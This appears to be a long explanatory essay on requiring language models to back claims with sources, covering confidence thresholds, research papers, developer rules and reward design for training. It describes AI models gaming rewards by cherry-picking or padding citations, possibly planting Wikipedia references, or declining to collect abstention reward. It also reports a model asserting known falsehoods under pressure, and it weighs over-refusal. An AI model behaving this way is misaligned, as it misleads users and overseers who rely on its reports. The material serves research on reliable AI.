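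The model shouldn't guess whether an accusation is true. If the user asks whether Tove Askernes took a bribe, the model can reply that it found no published report of one. If the user didn't ask, it shouldn't mention bribery, because saying "I found no evidence that Askernes took a bribe" raises the suspicion that she did. It also shouldn't guess at her remark about the railings, since a paraphrase needs a source as much as a quotation does.

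### How sure is sure enough?

Without a source requirement, a model could decide whether to answer by weighing its chance of being right against the cost of a mistake. Kalai and colleagues propose putting that cost into the instructions for tests. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If p is the model's chance of being right, its expected score from answering is

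> p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and silence scores zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t). Multiplying by (1 − t) shows that this is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t.

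Here is the result for a model that is 80% sure of the footbridge's opening date:

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 | "I don't know" |

Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula makes it 3.

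If an error does c times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the confidence threshold for answering is c/(1 + c). A wrong date in a pub quiz might do about as much harm as a right one does good, which makes the threshold 50%. If c is 99 for a wrong weight limit, the threshold is 99%, and if c is 999 for a false accusation, it is 99.9%.

If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses c points and silence earns s points, a model should answer only when its confidence is above (c + s)/(c + 1). One of the scoring schemes in *I-CALM* awards 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error, so the threshold is 70%. When silence does harm, s is negative and the threshold falls. Suppose someone is about to cross a bridge, and the model vaguely remembers that the bridge is closed because of a broken cable. If a false alarm loses 1 point and silence loses 0.5, the threshold is 25%, so the model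 should mention the closure even if it is only 30% confident. When the stakes are high, a model should therefore be more certain before it reassures someone, but it often needs less certainty to warn them.

Penalties for wrong answers can also reverse the ranking of two models. In Haas and colleagues' test without search, GPT-5 got about 51% of the questions right and 44% wrong, while Claude Opus 4 got about 19% right and 16% wrong. Without a penalty, GPT-5 scores much higher. With t = 0.75, GPT-5 would score about −0.8 per question and Claude Opus 4 about −0.3, and a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat both. This isn't a fair test of either model, because neither was told about a penalty, but it shows how much guessing can lower a score when errors are penalized.

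### Trading detail for certainty

A model that isn't confident enough to give an exact date may still be confident enough to give the year. Suppose it answers the question about the footbridge's opening ten times, giving 9 May 2009 five times, another day in May 2009 twice, a date in another month of 2009 twice, and 2006 once. If agreement between the answers is a fair guide to confidence, the model is 50% confident of the day, 70% of the month and 90% of the year. It should answer "2009" if the threshold is 75%, and "between 2000 and 2009" if the threshold is 95%.

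In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) tested a method that samples several answers from a model and combines them into one that is only as specific as the samples justify. They graded answers at several levels of precision, so "1961" and "4 August 1961" both counted as correct for Barack Obama's date of birth. The method raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average compared with ordinary answers, and by more for rarely mentioned subjects. Some of that gain comes from accepting vaguer answers, which are easier to get right. The method also can't detect an error when the model gives the same wrong year every time.

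Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove doubtful claims until the rest of the answer reaches a chosen level of reliability. Their method can be explained with 99 test questions and a target of 90%:

1. The model answers each question, and software splits the answers into claims and gives each claim a confidence score.
2. People mark every claim right or wrong.
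3. For each question, the software finds the lowest cutoff that would have removed all the wrong claims.
4. It sorts the 99 cutoffs from lowest to highest and takes the 90th.
5. When the model answers a new question, the software deletes every claim that scores below this cutoff.

If the new question is of the same kind as the others, the cutoff it needs is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that the cutoff in use is high enough to leave only correct claims. Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on biographies, factual questions and mathematics problems, and reached guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original output.

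The guarantee is an average over the questions. If the test questions are mostly about famous bridges, the method may reach 90% overall and still do badly on obscure ones. The guarantee also covers only questions like those in the test, so a developer who tested the method on biographies couldn't rely on the guarantee for drug doses.

Neither method provides a source, and the vaguer claim still needs one. The model can assert that the footbridge opened in 2009 only if it has a supporting document, such as a photograph caption that gives the year. Otherwise it must label the year as unsourced memory, just as it would the exact date.

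### When a flat source requirement works better

The threshold rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. Suppose a model is 95% confident of the dates it gives for obscure bridges but gets only 60% of them right. With t = 0.9, its confidence implies an average gain of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points per answer, but it actually loses an average of 3. A flat source requirement would have stopped it from asserting these dates, however confident it was.

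Developers can measure a model's calibration, but further training can worsen it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a set of exam questions after learning to predict text, and much less so after the training that followed. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to check this for each kind of question, because a model that is well calibrated on exam questions may not be on questions about footbridges.

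Readers also can't see how confident a model is. OpenAI tells its models to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them, and to use phrases such as "I think" and "It might be". These phrases are informative only if the reader knows how much doubt they express. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a test in which models chose from ten phrases with fixed meanings. "Likely" stood for 60% to 70% and "Highly likely" for 80% to 90%. A reader without that key can't know that the phrase for a confidence of 75% was "Very good chance".

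Researchers can test whether a model follows a threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses prompts that state the penalty for an error, and changes only that penalty between runs. A model that followed the threshold would abstain more often as the penalty rose. This experiment needs a list of correct answers, which the person asking about the footbridge doesn't have, though that person can check a link.

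Someone also has to choose the threshold t. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they think this is impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. It also depends on people who aren't users. A developer who isn't harmed when Askernes loses a commission has little reason to set t at 99.9%.

The flat rule also blocks true claims, so the threshold rule is better when the developer has measured the model's accuracy on that kind of question and any harm from a wrong answer would be small and fall on the user. For example, someone who wants a five-letter river for a crossword doesn't need a citation.

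Even when a model has a source, it should consider how likely the claim is to be true. An AI-written travel page may support the figure of 4.2 million crowns and still be a poor reason to believe it. For claims that need a source, the model should therefore have a document that supports the claim, and the claim should be likely enough to be true, given where the document comes from.

### Does an assertion require knowledge?

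Philosophers disagree about whether people should assert things they don't know. Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowing and Asserting* (1996) that people should assert only what they know. Suppose one of a million lottery tickets has won, but nobody has announced the result. Someone who tells a friend "Your ticket didn't win" is almost certainly right, but the friend could fairly object that the speaker doesn't know this, so a high probability isn't enough to justify the assertion. It is also normal to respond to an assertion with "How do you know?", which makes sense if the speaker was supposed to know.

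Jennifer Lackey argued in *Norms of Assertion* (2007) that a speaker can properly assert a claim she has good reason to believe, even if she doesn't know it. In her best-known example, a teacher named Stella rejects evolution because of her religious faith but recognises that the scientific evidence supports it. She tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella doesn't believe this, so on the usual view of knowledge she doesn't know it. Lackey thinks she is still right to say it, because it would be reasonable to believe and she says it for that reason.

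The lottery argument is a problem for the threshold rule. If an audit found that 9,999 of every 10,000 engineers on council projects took bribes, the chance that Askernes did would be 99.99%, above even the 99.9% threshold. It would still be wrong to announce that she took a bribe when nobody has evidence about her in particular. A source requirement gives the right result here, because the audit supports a claim about engineers in general and contains nothing about Askernes.

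Suppose a model relies on a reputable newspaper that misprinted the bridge's opening year. Williamson would say the model broke the rule but has a good excuse, while Lackey would say it did nothing wrong. A source requirement is closer to Lackey's view, because meeting it depends on the model's grounds for a claim rather than on whether the claim is true. It can also be applied without deciding whether a model can know or believe anything.

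But a source requirement is stricter than either philosopher's norm in one respect, because neither norm requires people to produce the book where they read a fact. The reason for asking more of a model has to be that its readers often have only the answer to go on.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules about uncertainty mostly base what a model should do on how confident it is, so they are closer to the threshold rule than to a source requirement.

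OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It gives no numbers, but if these outcomes were worth 1, 0.7, 0, −1 and −3 points, a model should give no answer when its chance of being right is below about 59%, hedge between 59% and 87%, and answer confidently above that. If confident errors did more harm, hedging would be best over a wider range.

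If a model isn't confident enough, OpenAI tells it to look for more information with a tool, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. It should round numbers it is unsure of. If asked how many large animal species died out in the last ice age, it may answer "over 100" or "100-150" but not "127".

Some of OpenAI's examples would fail a source requirement. In one, the model may explain why a company wants to acquire another by saying "there are reports suggesting" a reason, without naming a report. In an example about the population of Paraguay, OpenAI approves "approximately 6,972,807", which the model found by searching and attributes to a website's version of United Nations data. OpenAI rejects 6,109,644, attributed to the 2022 census, as probably out of date. But the first figure is 14% higher, too much for less than three years of growth, so the two sources probably disagree.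 A better answer would give both figures, rounded and with their dates.

OpenAI also allows invention when nobody would mistake it for fact. If a user writing satire asks for made-up government statistics, the model may supply them and invent an attribution to a finance ministry. More worryingly, a developer who builds a product on the model can explicitly instruct it to mislead users about some things, such as which model they are talking to.

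OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the update of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. A question that assumes Askernes went to prison has such a premise. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI presents the document as a target for its models, not a description of how they already behave.

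*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "calibrated" among the parts of honesty that it covers. Anthropic gives more specific instructions in the system prompt, a text that Claude receives at the start of each conversation. According to the version of 28 May 2026, in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), if Claude isn't certain that something it recalls is true and relevant, it should say so and suggest turning on web search. For current events, it should give its latest information and note that this may be outdated. Claude also avoids persuasive writing that attributes fictional quotations to real public figures.

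That is close to the third response in the footbridge example, except that Claude has to give the warning only when it is uncertain. If it confidently misremembers the opening date, the instruction doesn't apply.

Claude's published instructions are also incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of the prompt for its current models, used in some chats with web search turned off. After Anthropic published the *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) on 1 September, the programmer Simon Willison asked that model about an instruction missing from the page. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) reports that Claude's reply described further blocks of text after the published part, including "web search and citation guidelines". A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this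 account fits Anthropic's description. If it is right, the public can't read the rules that matter most here, which apply when Claude can look things up.

A model may also break a written rule under pressure. In a September 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". It more often followed system-prompt instructions to assert claims it knew to be false.

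Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app have focused on harm. Gemini is meant to avoid factual errors that could seriously damage someone's health, safety or finances. This resembles the high-stakes trigger, but it is a standard for accuracy and doesn't require Gemini to show a source.

### What is lost when a model stays silent

A source requirement excludes knowledge that nobody has published. Everyone in Orrevik may know that schoolchildren chose the colour of the railings, but a model can't cite that if nobody has recorded it. Wikipedia has the same problem. In 2011, a project funded by the Wikimedia Foundation tried to solve it by having Achal Prabhala and other volunteers record people in India and South Africa describing local games and customs, so that editors could cite the recordings. This is the right remedy when the knowledge matters, because other people can check a recording.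 In the meantime, a model can pass on harmless local knowledge as unsourced memory. It would seldom have much to pass on, because it learned from text and so knows little that people haven't written down.

Requiring a source would hurt speakers of smaller languages more than English speakers, because fewer documents exist in their languages. A model can reduce this harm by accepting a source in any language, quoting the original passage and translating it. A Norwegian council record is good evidence for a reader in Kenya, who can check the translation by running the passage through another translator. If no document exists in any language, dropping the requirement wouldn't help these speakers much. They would get more unsourced guesses, because a model's memory is also likely to be weakest on subjects that people have seldom written about.

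A model running on a phone without a connection can't open web pages, but it can still explain how suspension bridges work, calculate 15% of a sum and answer questions about a document that the user supplies. It can also give other details from memory and label them as unsourced. A developer could store a reference work on the device, since free software already lets people read Wikipedia offline. The user could then open the cited article without a connection.

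Refusals also annoy people, and companies have commercial reasons to avoid them. In the release notes for its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI promised fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. Heise's *European Broadcasting Union* reports that assistants declined to answer only 0.5% of questions about the news in a study by public broadcasters. If a source requirement made a chatbot refuse a third of questions, many users would switch to one that guessed.

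A model should withhold only the claims it can't source and answer the rest of the question. If it can't find a source for a footbridge's cost, it should still explain the cables, give the opening date if it has a source for that, and say in one sentence what it couldn't find. It should also search before it declines, since a refusal is most annoying when a single search would have answered the question. OpenAI is right to count "This question is too hard for me" as a failure when the model hasn't tried. Some users will still prefer a chatbot that always gives a figure, and a developer who adopts this rule has to accept losing some of them.

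Vague answers can also mislead. Listeners usually assume that a speaker is being as specific as they can, as the philosopher Paul Grice described in his work on conversation. Someone who reads that the footbridge "opened before 2015" will probably guess 2013 or 2014. If it opened in 2009, a true sentence has misled them. The model can prevent this by explaining why it is being vague: "A photograph from 2015 shows the bridge in use, but I found nothing that gives the year it opened." For a drug dose, an honest explanation isn't enough, because "a moderate amount is safe" could still lead someone to take too much. The model should give no amount and send the user to the leaflet or a pharmacist.

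## How could the rule be trained into a model?

Once a model has learned to predict text, developers can change its behaviour with reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, software gives each answer a score, called a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the answers with above-average scores more likely. To train a source requirement into a model this way, a developer has to turn the requirement into a score.

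For an answer about the Orrevik footbridge, this takes five steps:

| Step | Example | Who or what can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims | The opening date and the cost become two claims | A language model |
| Label each claim's trigger | The cost contains a number that the reader can't work out | Software finds numbers and names; a language model judges the rest |
| Look for a source | Open the page the answer cites | Ordinary software |
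| Judge support | Do the council's accounts give 4.2 million crowns? | A language model, with people checking a sample |
| Score the answer | Add up the rewards and penalties | Ordinary software, once people have chosen the amounts |

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, automated most of this to train a model to make fewer false claims. One language model extracted the claims and judged them against the results of Google searches. An existing program for this took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training. The researchers cut the time to under five seconds by running the searches and judgements in parallel.

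Labelling which claims trigger the source requirement is the least developed step. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a judge that could exempt a sentence from needing support only if it was something like an opinion, a greeting or a question. They told the judge not to use its own knowledge of the world, so a sentence about how suspension bridges work would count as unsupported unless the supplied document explained it. A source requirement would need a judge that can recognise common knowledge and simple arithmetic as well. The judge would also have to recognise accusations and other controversial claims. Redi and colleagues' classifier struggled with these, so a developer should have people check a sample of the labels.

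### How reliable are the judges?

Software can tell whether a link opens and whether a quotation matches the page word for word, but deciding whether a page supports a claim is harder. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on this task. They took a long report on 25 topics, altered about 60% of its claims, and compared the models' verdicts on 624 citations with human-reviewed labels. Agreement was between 0.58 and 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

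The judges rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest alterations and nearly all of those altered to state the opposite of the truth. Their main fault was rejecting good citations. Each judge rejected between 18% and 47% of these, but the rates are approximate because there were only about 115 good citations.

Such errors matter more if an answer loses its whole reward when one claim fails. Suppose an answer has five claims, all with good citations, and the judge's errors are independent. A judge that wrongly rejects 18% of good citations will pass the answer only 37% of the time (0.82⁵). One that rejects 47% will pass it 4% of the time. Training would then discourage the model from citing more claims, even when it cites them correctly.

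The judge that rejected 47% was GPT-OSS-120B, which Wang and colleagues had used to compute their rewards. They chose it partly because it was strict, and an early trial with a different judge gave worse results. Their task was different, since their judge often compared answers with a supplied document. But its strictness may be one reason their models learned to write shorter answers.

A better judge need not be expensive. Leung and colleagues compared eight models at judging whether a source supports a claim and found no statistically clear difference between them, though the most expensive cost 49 times as much per verdict as the cheapest. The price per verdict matters because training needs so many. One pass through 4,000 questions, with eight answers to each and ten claims per answer, takes 320,000 verdicts.

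### WebGPT and GopherCite

Early systems relied on human judges. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a simple text browser to search, follow links and save extracts as references. The model first learned from about 6,000 examples of people using the browser. The researchers then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a second model, a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

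WebGPT had to save at least one reference before it could answer. The references were meant to help the evaluators who compared answers, because checking a claim against an extract is much easier than researching it from scratch. Nakano and colleagues warned that this setup encourages a model to cherry-pick references that evaluators will find convincing. They also noted that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that training would probably reinforce this if the model ever did it by chance. A developer should therefore let a model read web pages during training but not change them.

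DeepMind's GopherCite came closer to a source requirement. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) required it to support each answer with a quotation, and the software allowed only quotations that appeared word for word in the retrieved page. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. GopherCite met both standards on 80% of the questions in a factual set and 67% in a set that asked for explanations. It could also reply "I don't know" when its best answer scored below a threshold. When it declined about 30% of the questions, more than 90% of the remaining factual answers and more than 80% of the remaining explanations met both standards.

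Supported answers could still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. On a set of questions designed to elicit misconceptions, raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% true and informative.

Some true claims also have no quotation to support them. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". A list of every president's occupations would support it, but no single sentence is likely to. A judge should accept several sources and a short argument for these, or the model will learn to avoid making such claims.

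### Scoring three answers

Suppose a user asks what the footbridge cost, and the council's accounts are online. Three possible answers are:

- "4.2 million crowns", with a link to the right page of the accounts;
- "a substantial sum", which any reader could have guessed;
- "6.8 million crowns", with a reference to a council report that doesn't exist.

One simple reward subtracts a point for every specific detail without a supporting source. Another adds a point for every citation. A third combines five terms:

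- +1 if a cited source supports the answer to what the user asked;
- −1 for each claim that needs a source and has none that supports it;
- −2 for each invented reference;
- −0.25 for each real citation that supports nothing;
- +0.2 for truthfully reporting that a search found no source.

If the judge makes no mistakes, the rewards are:

| Answer | Penalty for unsourced detail only | Reward for citations only | Combined reward |
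|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million, with the accounts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A substantial sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.8 million, with an invented report | −1 | 1 | −3 |

If training uses only the penalty, the vague phrase scores the same as the sourced figure, so the model gains nothing by searching for the accounts. A realistic judge makes mistakes, and these give the vague phrase the higher score. If the judge wrongly rejects 30% of good citations, the sourced figure scores −0.3 on average, while "a substantial sum" still scores 0.

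If training rewards only citations, the invented report gets the same reward as the real accounts and takes less work to produce. Adding four irrelevant links to the sourced figure also raises the reward from 1 to 5.

The combined reward corrects both faults. Four irrelevant links now reduce the sourced answer's reward from 1 to 0. If the accounts aren't online, the best choice is to state that the search failed, which scores 0.2. An invented report scores −3, and software can catch it without a judge because there is no report to open.

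This still depends on how often the judge rejects good citations. Each time it does, the model loses 1 point for the claim and 0.25 for the link. At a rejection rate of 30%, giving the sourced figure earns an average of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.25, or about 0.33, which is still better than declining. Above about 36%, declining earns more, and the model would learn to say it had found no source even when it had the accounts. The strictest judge that Leung and colleagues tested exceeded that rate.

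For an accusation against Tove Askernes, the penalty for lacking support should be much larger than 1.

### What happened in real training

Experiments have found similar effects. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, with different rewards. One copy earned a reward only if every sentence was supported. Another earned it for covering the points on a checklist, which other language models had written for each question. A third received half its reward for support, 40% for coverage and 10% for beating an answer by the original model. The results on four tests of factual accuracy were:

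| Reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Coverage score (0 to 1) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21% | 0.46 | 16 |
| Support only | 41% | 0.33 | 12 |
| Coverage only | 10% | 0.55 | 36 |
| Combined | 27% | 0.50 | 25 |

Rewarding only support made the model leave out things the user needed, and rewarding only coverage made it write three times as many claims with far less care. Rewarding both modestly improved support and coverage, but about three in four answers still contained an unsupported sentence. A second small model showed the same pattern.

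Shorter answers aren't necessarily less informative. In their 2025 experiments, Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for biographies. Before training, it made 16.6 claims per answer, of which 28.7% (about 4.8) were correct. After one version of the training, it made only 8.0 claims per answer, but 75.7% (about 6.1) were correct. After another version, it made 5.2, of which only about 2.7 were correct. When the researchers rewarded the number of claims instead, answers became longer but less accurate.

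Models also learn to get a high reward without helping the user. When Chen and colleagues rewarded accuracy and detail, their model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he was an immigration lawyer and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. They then added a reward term for whether the answer was better than one from the original model. The final version made 23% more factual statements, and the share of statements that were false or unverified fell by 23.1 percentage points on average. In the footbridge example, the reward of 1 applies only to what the user asked, so a model can't get it with well-sourced facts about cables.

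An accurate judge can't fix a badly designed reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained model whose answers were rated better than the original model's when strong judges followed a checklist, but worse when similar judges compared overall quality. The checklist rewarded completeness more than it penalised wordiness and factual errors. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that training a model to score well with a general-purpose judge made its long answers less accurate. Training with a reward that checked answers against retrieved documents reduced the share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-4B's long answers from 66.2% to 37.7%.

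Most of this work trains models to be accurate, not to cite sources. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) even avoids searching during training by checking answers against facts the original model reliably recalls. This uses fewer resources, but it doesn't reward a model for looking for a source when it already recalls the opening date correctly.

A separate reward for citations may not be needed throughout training. *DR Tulu* (2025) compares two copies of a research model, one of which stopped receiving a citation reward halfway through. That copy averaged 61.2 across four tests, and the other averaged 60.6. But an average score can rise even when citations get worse, so a developer who drops the reward should keep measuring citation quality separately.

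### Rewarding the model for declining

Models quickly learn to decline. In training, Wang and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct short answer, 0.1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. On one set of very hard questions, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, and its right answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. The model had learned almost nothing new about these questions except when to decline them. On easier trivia questions, though, its right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%.

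It is difficult to choose the right reward for declining to answer. *KARL* (2026) explains that if only right answers are rewarded, the model stops declining altogether. If declining earns a fixed reward, the model may decline too much on hard questions. Suppose it answers a question four times, with three wrong answers worth 0 and one "I don't know" worth 0.1. "I don't know" scores above the group's average, so training makes it more likely. Many training methods also divide each reward by the spread of the group's rewards, so lowering the reward for "I don't know" from 0.9 to 0.1 makes no difference in such groups.

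*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a reward for declining that is higher for questions the agent usually gets wrong. Declining earns roughly 0.2 on a question the agent gets right 80% of the time, and 0.9 on one it gets right 10% of the time. A penalty discourages the agent from declining everything. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate rewards for "I don't know" can greatly reduce wrong answers without badly harming performance, particularly in larger models.

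With a source requirement, the model might similarly learn to search once, give up and take the 0.2 points for declining. A developer can prevent this by including questions that are known to have a source and giving no reward for declining them. Other questions should have no available source, so that the model also practises reporting that it could not find one.

### SelfCite and citations that make a difference

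A judge of support can't tell whether the model used the page it cites. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, addressed this by removing text and measuring the effect. If the model becomes much less likely to write a claim once the cited sentences are gone, those sentences were necessary. If it remains likely to write the claim with only those sentences available, they were sufficient. Adding the two measures gives a simple reward:

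> log p(claim | cited text only) − log p(claim | everything except the cited text)

Here p is the model's own probability of writing the claim, so the reward can be computed without labels from a human or outside judge. Suppose the probability of "4.2 million crowns" is 0.60 given only the relevant line of the accounts, and 0.05 given everything except that line. Using natural logarithms, the reward for citing that line is log 0.60 − log 0.05, or about 2.5. If the model cites a line about the railings, the two probabilities might be reversed, and the reward would be about −2.5.

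Chuang and colleagues had an eight-billion-parameter model propose ten citations for each statement and keep the one with the highest reward. They then used preference training, which Ando and Harada also used, to teach the model to prefer these citations to its original ones. The model's citation score, which combines precision with how fully the citations support each statement, rose from 73.8 to 77.9 out of 100. It reached 79.1 when the trained model also chose among ten candidates while answering.

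Padding was a problem here too. The improved citations were slightly longer than the originals, and the model learned to cite more text rather than better text. On questions that required several documents, its precision was only 62.9. When the researchers added random nearby sentences to the original citations to remove the difference in length, precision was 82.3. Too much training caused a similar problem. With 8,000 examples instead of 2,000, citations were nearly twice as long and the overall score was lower.

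SelfCite chooses citations for statements the model has already written, so it doesn't teach the model to withhold an unsourced claim. Its reward works poorly for facts the model knows well. A model is almost as likely to write that the Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883 without the cited page as with it, so the reward is near zero even for a perfect citation. The reward can also reinforce a misreading. If the model takes a sentence about when construction began as giving the opening year, removing that sentence will change its answer, although the sentence doesn't support it. A developer should therefore combine this reward with a judge that checks whether the cited text supports the claim.

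Another approach is to train the model to connect what it remembers with the documents it learned from. Huang and colleagues' exercises did this, with limited success. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions Quote-Tuning, which trains a model to quote word for word from its training data without retrieval. Software could search for such a quotation in the training text, but the reader would still need a public copy of the document. For now, retrieval is the more practical way to provide one.

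### Citing while writing or afterwards

A model can cite sources while it writes an answer, or write the answer first and add citations afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of each kind on four datasets. Citing afterwards usually included more of the expected citations. On one dataset of open-ended questions, the most advanced method of this kind included 75% of them, compared with 37% for its counterpart that cited while writing. On a dataset of claims to verify, citing while writing was more accurate (94% against 75%), but it included only 27% of the expected citations, compared with 74% for citing afterwards.

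Two human reviewers also found that every claim was properly supported in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards, and in 69% of those with citations added during writing. Both approaches often produced citations that were invented or came from outside the expected set (37% and 41%, respectively). Nearly all the methods used the same small model from 2024, so current systems may do much better. Retrieval made more difference than the timing of the citations. Adding retrieval to methods that cited while writing raised their accuracy on the claims to verify from 27% to 77%.

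These results don't settle which approach suits a source requirement, because citations added afterwards aren't faithful and the system may attach a citation to every sentence. The model should retrieve documents first and write from them. A second step can then check each citation, look for a better one if it fails, and remove the claim if there is none. This keeps most of the benefit of a second step without using it to justify whatever the model wrote.

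A third method reads citations from the model's internal workings. As a model writes each word, components called attention heads give different weights to different parts of the text it has been given. *Reading Citations from Attention* identifies the head that best follows the supporting evidence and cites the sentences that head weights most. If the weight is spread thinly across the document, the software adds no citation. The method needs no extra training and scored between 82.7 and 86.4 on the same test Chuang and colleagues used. A developer could treat a missing citation as a sign that the claim came from memory. But a high weight doesn't prove that the model relied on a sentence, and only someone with access to the model's internals can use the method.

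### How finely to attach citations

Models seem to cite paragraphs better than single sentences, although readers want a citation to lead them to the exact sentence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues divided documents into numbered blocks of 1 to 32 sentences and had four models cite the blocks. They compared only citations that covered similar amounts of text. When Llama 3.3 70B cited between four and seven sentences in total, its citation score was 0.51 with single-sentence blocks and 0.69 with blocks of four. Blocks of four or eight sentences were usually best.

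One reason is that a sentence often depends on its neighbours. If one sentence of a council report names the footbridge and the next reads "It cost 4.2 million crowns", neither sentence alone supports a claim about the bridge's cost. But very large blocks contain so much irrelevant text that the models miss some of the evidence. Block size made little difference to whether the answers themselves were correct.

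The researchers acknowledge that the scoring favoured larger blocks. A block counted as relevant if any part of it was, so a block of eight sentences could qualify with only one useful sentence, and a reader would still have to search all eight to find it. The best compromise is for the model to cite a paragraph and the software to highlight the sentence containing the figure.

### Training, instructions or an outside checker?

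A developer can put the rule in the model's training, in its instructions, or in a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it.

Training can teach skills that are hard to put into words, such as when to keep searching. But trained behavior is slow to change, and training can affect tasks to which the rule shouldn't apply. *From Refuse to Richness* reports that when Qwen3-4B was rewarded only for supported sentences, its win rate against a fixed opponent in creative writing fell from 21% to 11%. Training data should therefore include fiction and other tasks in which the model may invent freely.

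A trained habit may also disappear in a new setting. Wang and colleagues trained a model on questions, half of which came with an instruction to say "I don't know" when there was no answer. When they tested it without the instruction, it declined none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt. The models they studied were small, and larger ones may generalise better, but a developer shouldn't assume that training alone is enough.

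Instructions are easy to change and to publish. A medical service could require a source for every dose, and a crossword helper could drop the requirement. But the model may not follow them, as Anthropic found when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 under pressure. A company that builds a product on the model may also be able to override them.

A checker doesn't rely on the model to follow the rule. In the early systems, choosing among answers with a separate scorer helped more than reinforcement learning did. On Menick and colleagues' factual questions, reinforcement learning raised the share of GopherCite's first answers that were plausible and supported from 50% to 61%. When the scorer chose the best of 64 answers from the version without reinforcement learning, the share was 80%.

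Checking takes time and money, and a strict checker also removes good claims. If it wrongly rejects 30% of good citations, an answer with ten well-sourced claims will lose about three. The checker should block an unsupported accusation, but it could mark an ordinary date or cost as unconfirmed instead of deleting it, since participants in Li and Aral's experiment responded to such marks.

The safest approach combines training, instructions and a checker. Training should teach the model to search and to write from what it finds, and instructions should set the triggers for each product. The checker should test every link and quotation and judge whether each source supports its claim. The judge used for this should be different from the one that supplied the training rewards, because the model may have learned to exploit that judge's mistakes.

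## How could an outsider check that a model follows the rule?

The public usually can't inspect a model's training or the software that checks its answers, but anyone can inspect the answers themselves. A newspaper, university or regulator could audit a source requirement in six steps:

1. Choose the questions. Some should have a source that the auditor has already found, and others should have none.
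2. Split each answer into claims. The answer about the Orrevik footbridge had six.
3. Label the triggers, so that the claim about the cables doesn't count as missing a source.
4. Open every source the model cites, on the same day, and save a copy of the page.
5. Judge whether the page supports the claim.
6. Test whether the model relied on the page, by changing or removing it and asking again.

An outsider can do the first five steps with an ordinary account. The sixth usually requires more control over what the model reads than a chatbot's website allows.

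### What to measure

Four figures cover most of what can go wrong:

- Citation coverage is the share of claims needing a source that carry one.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.
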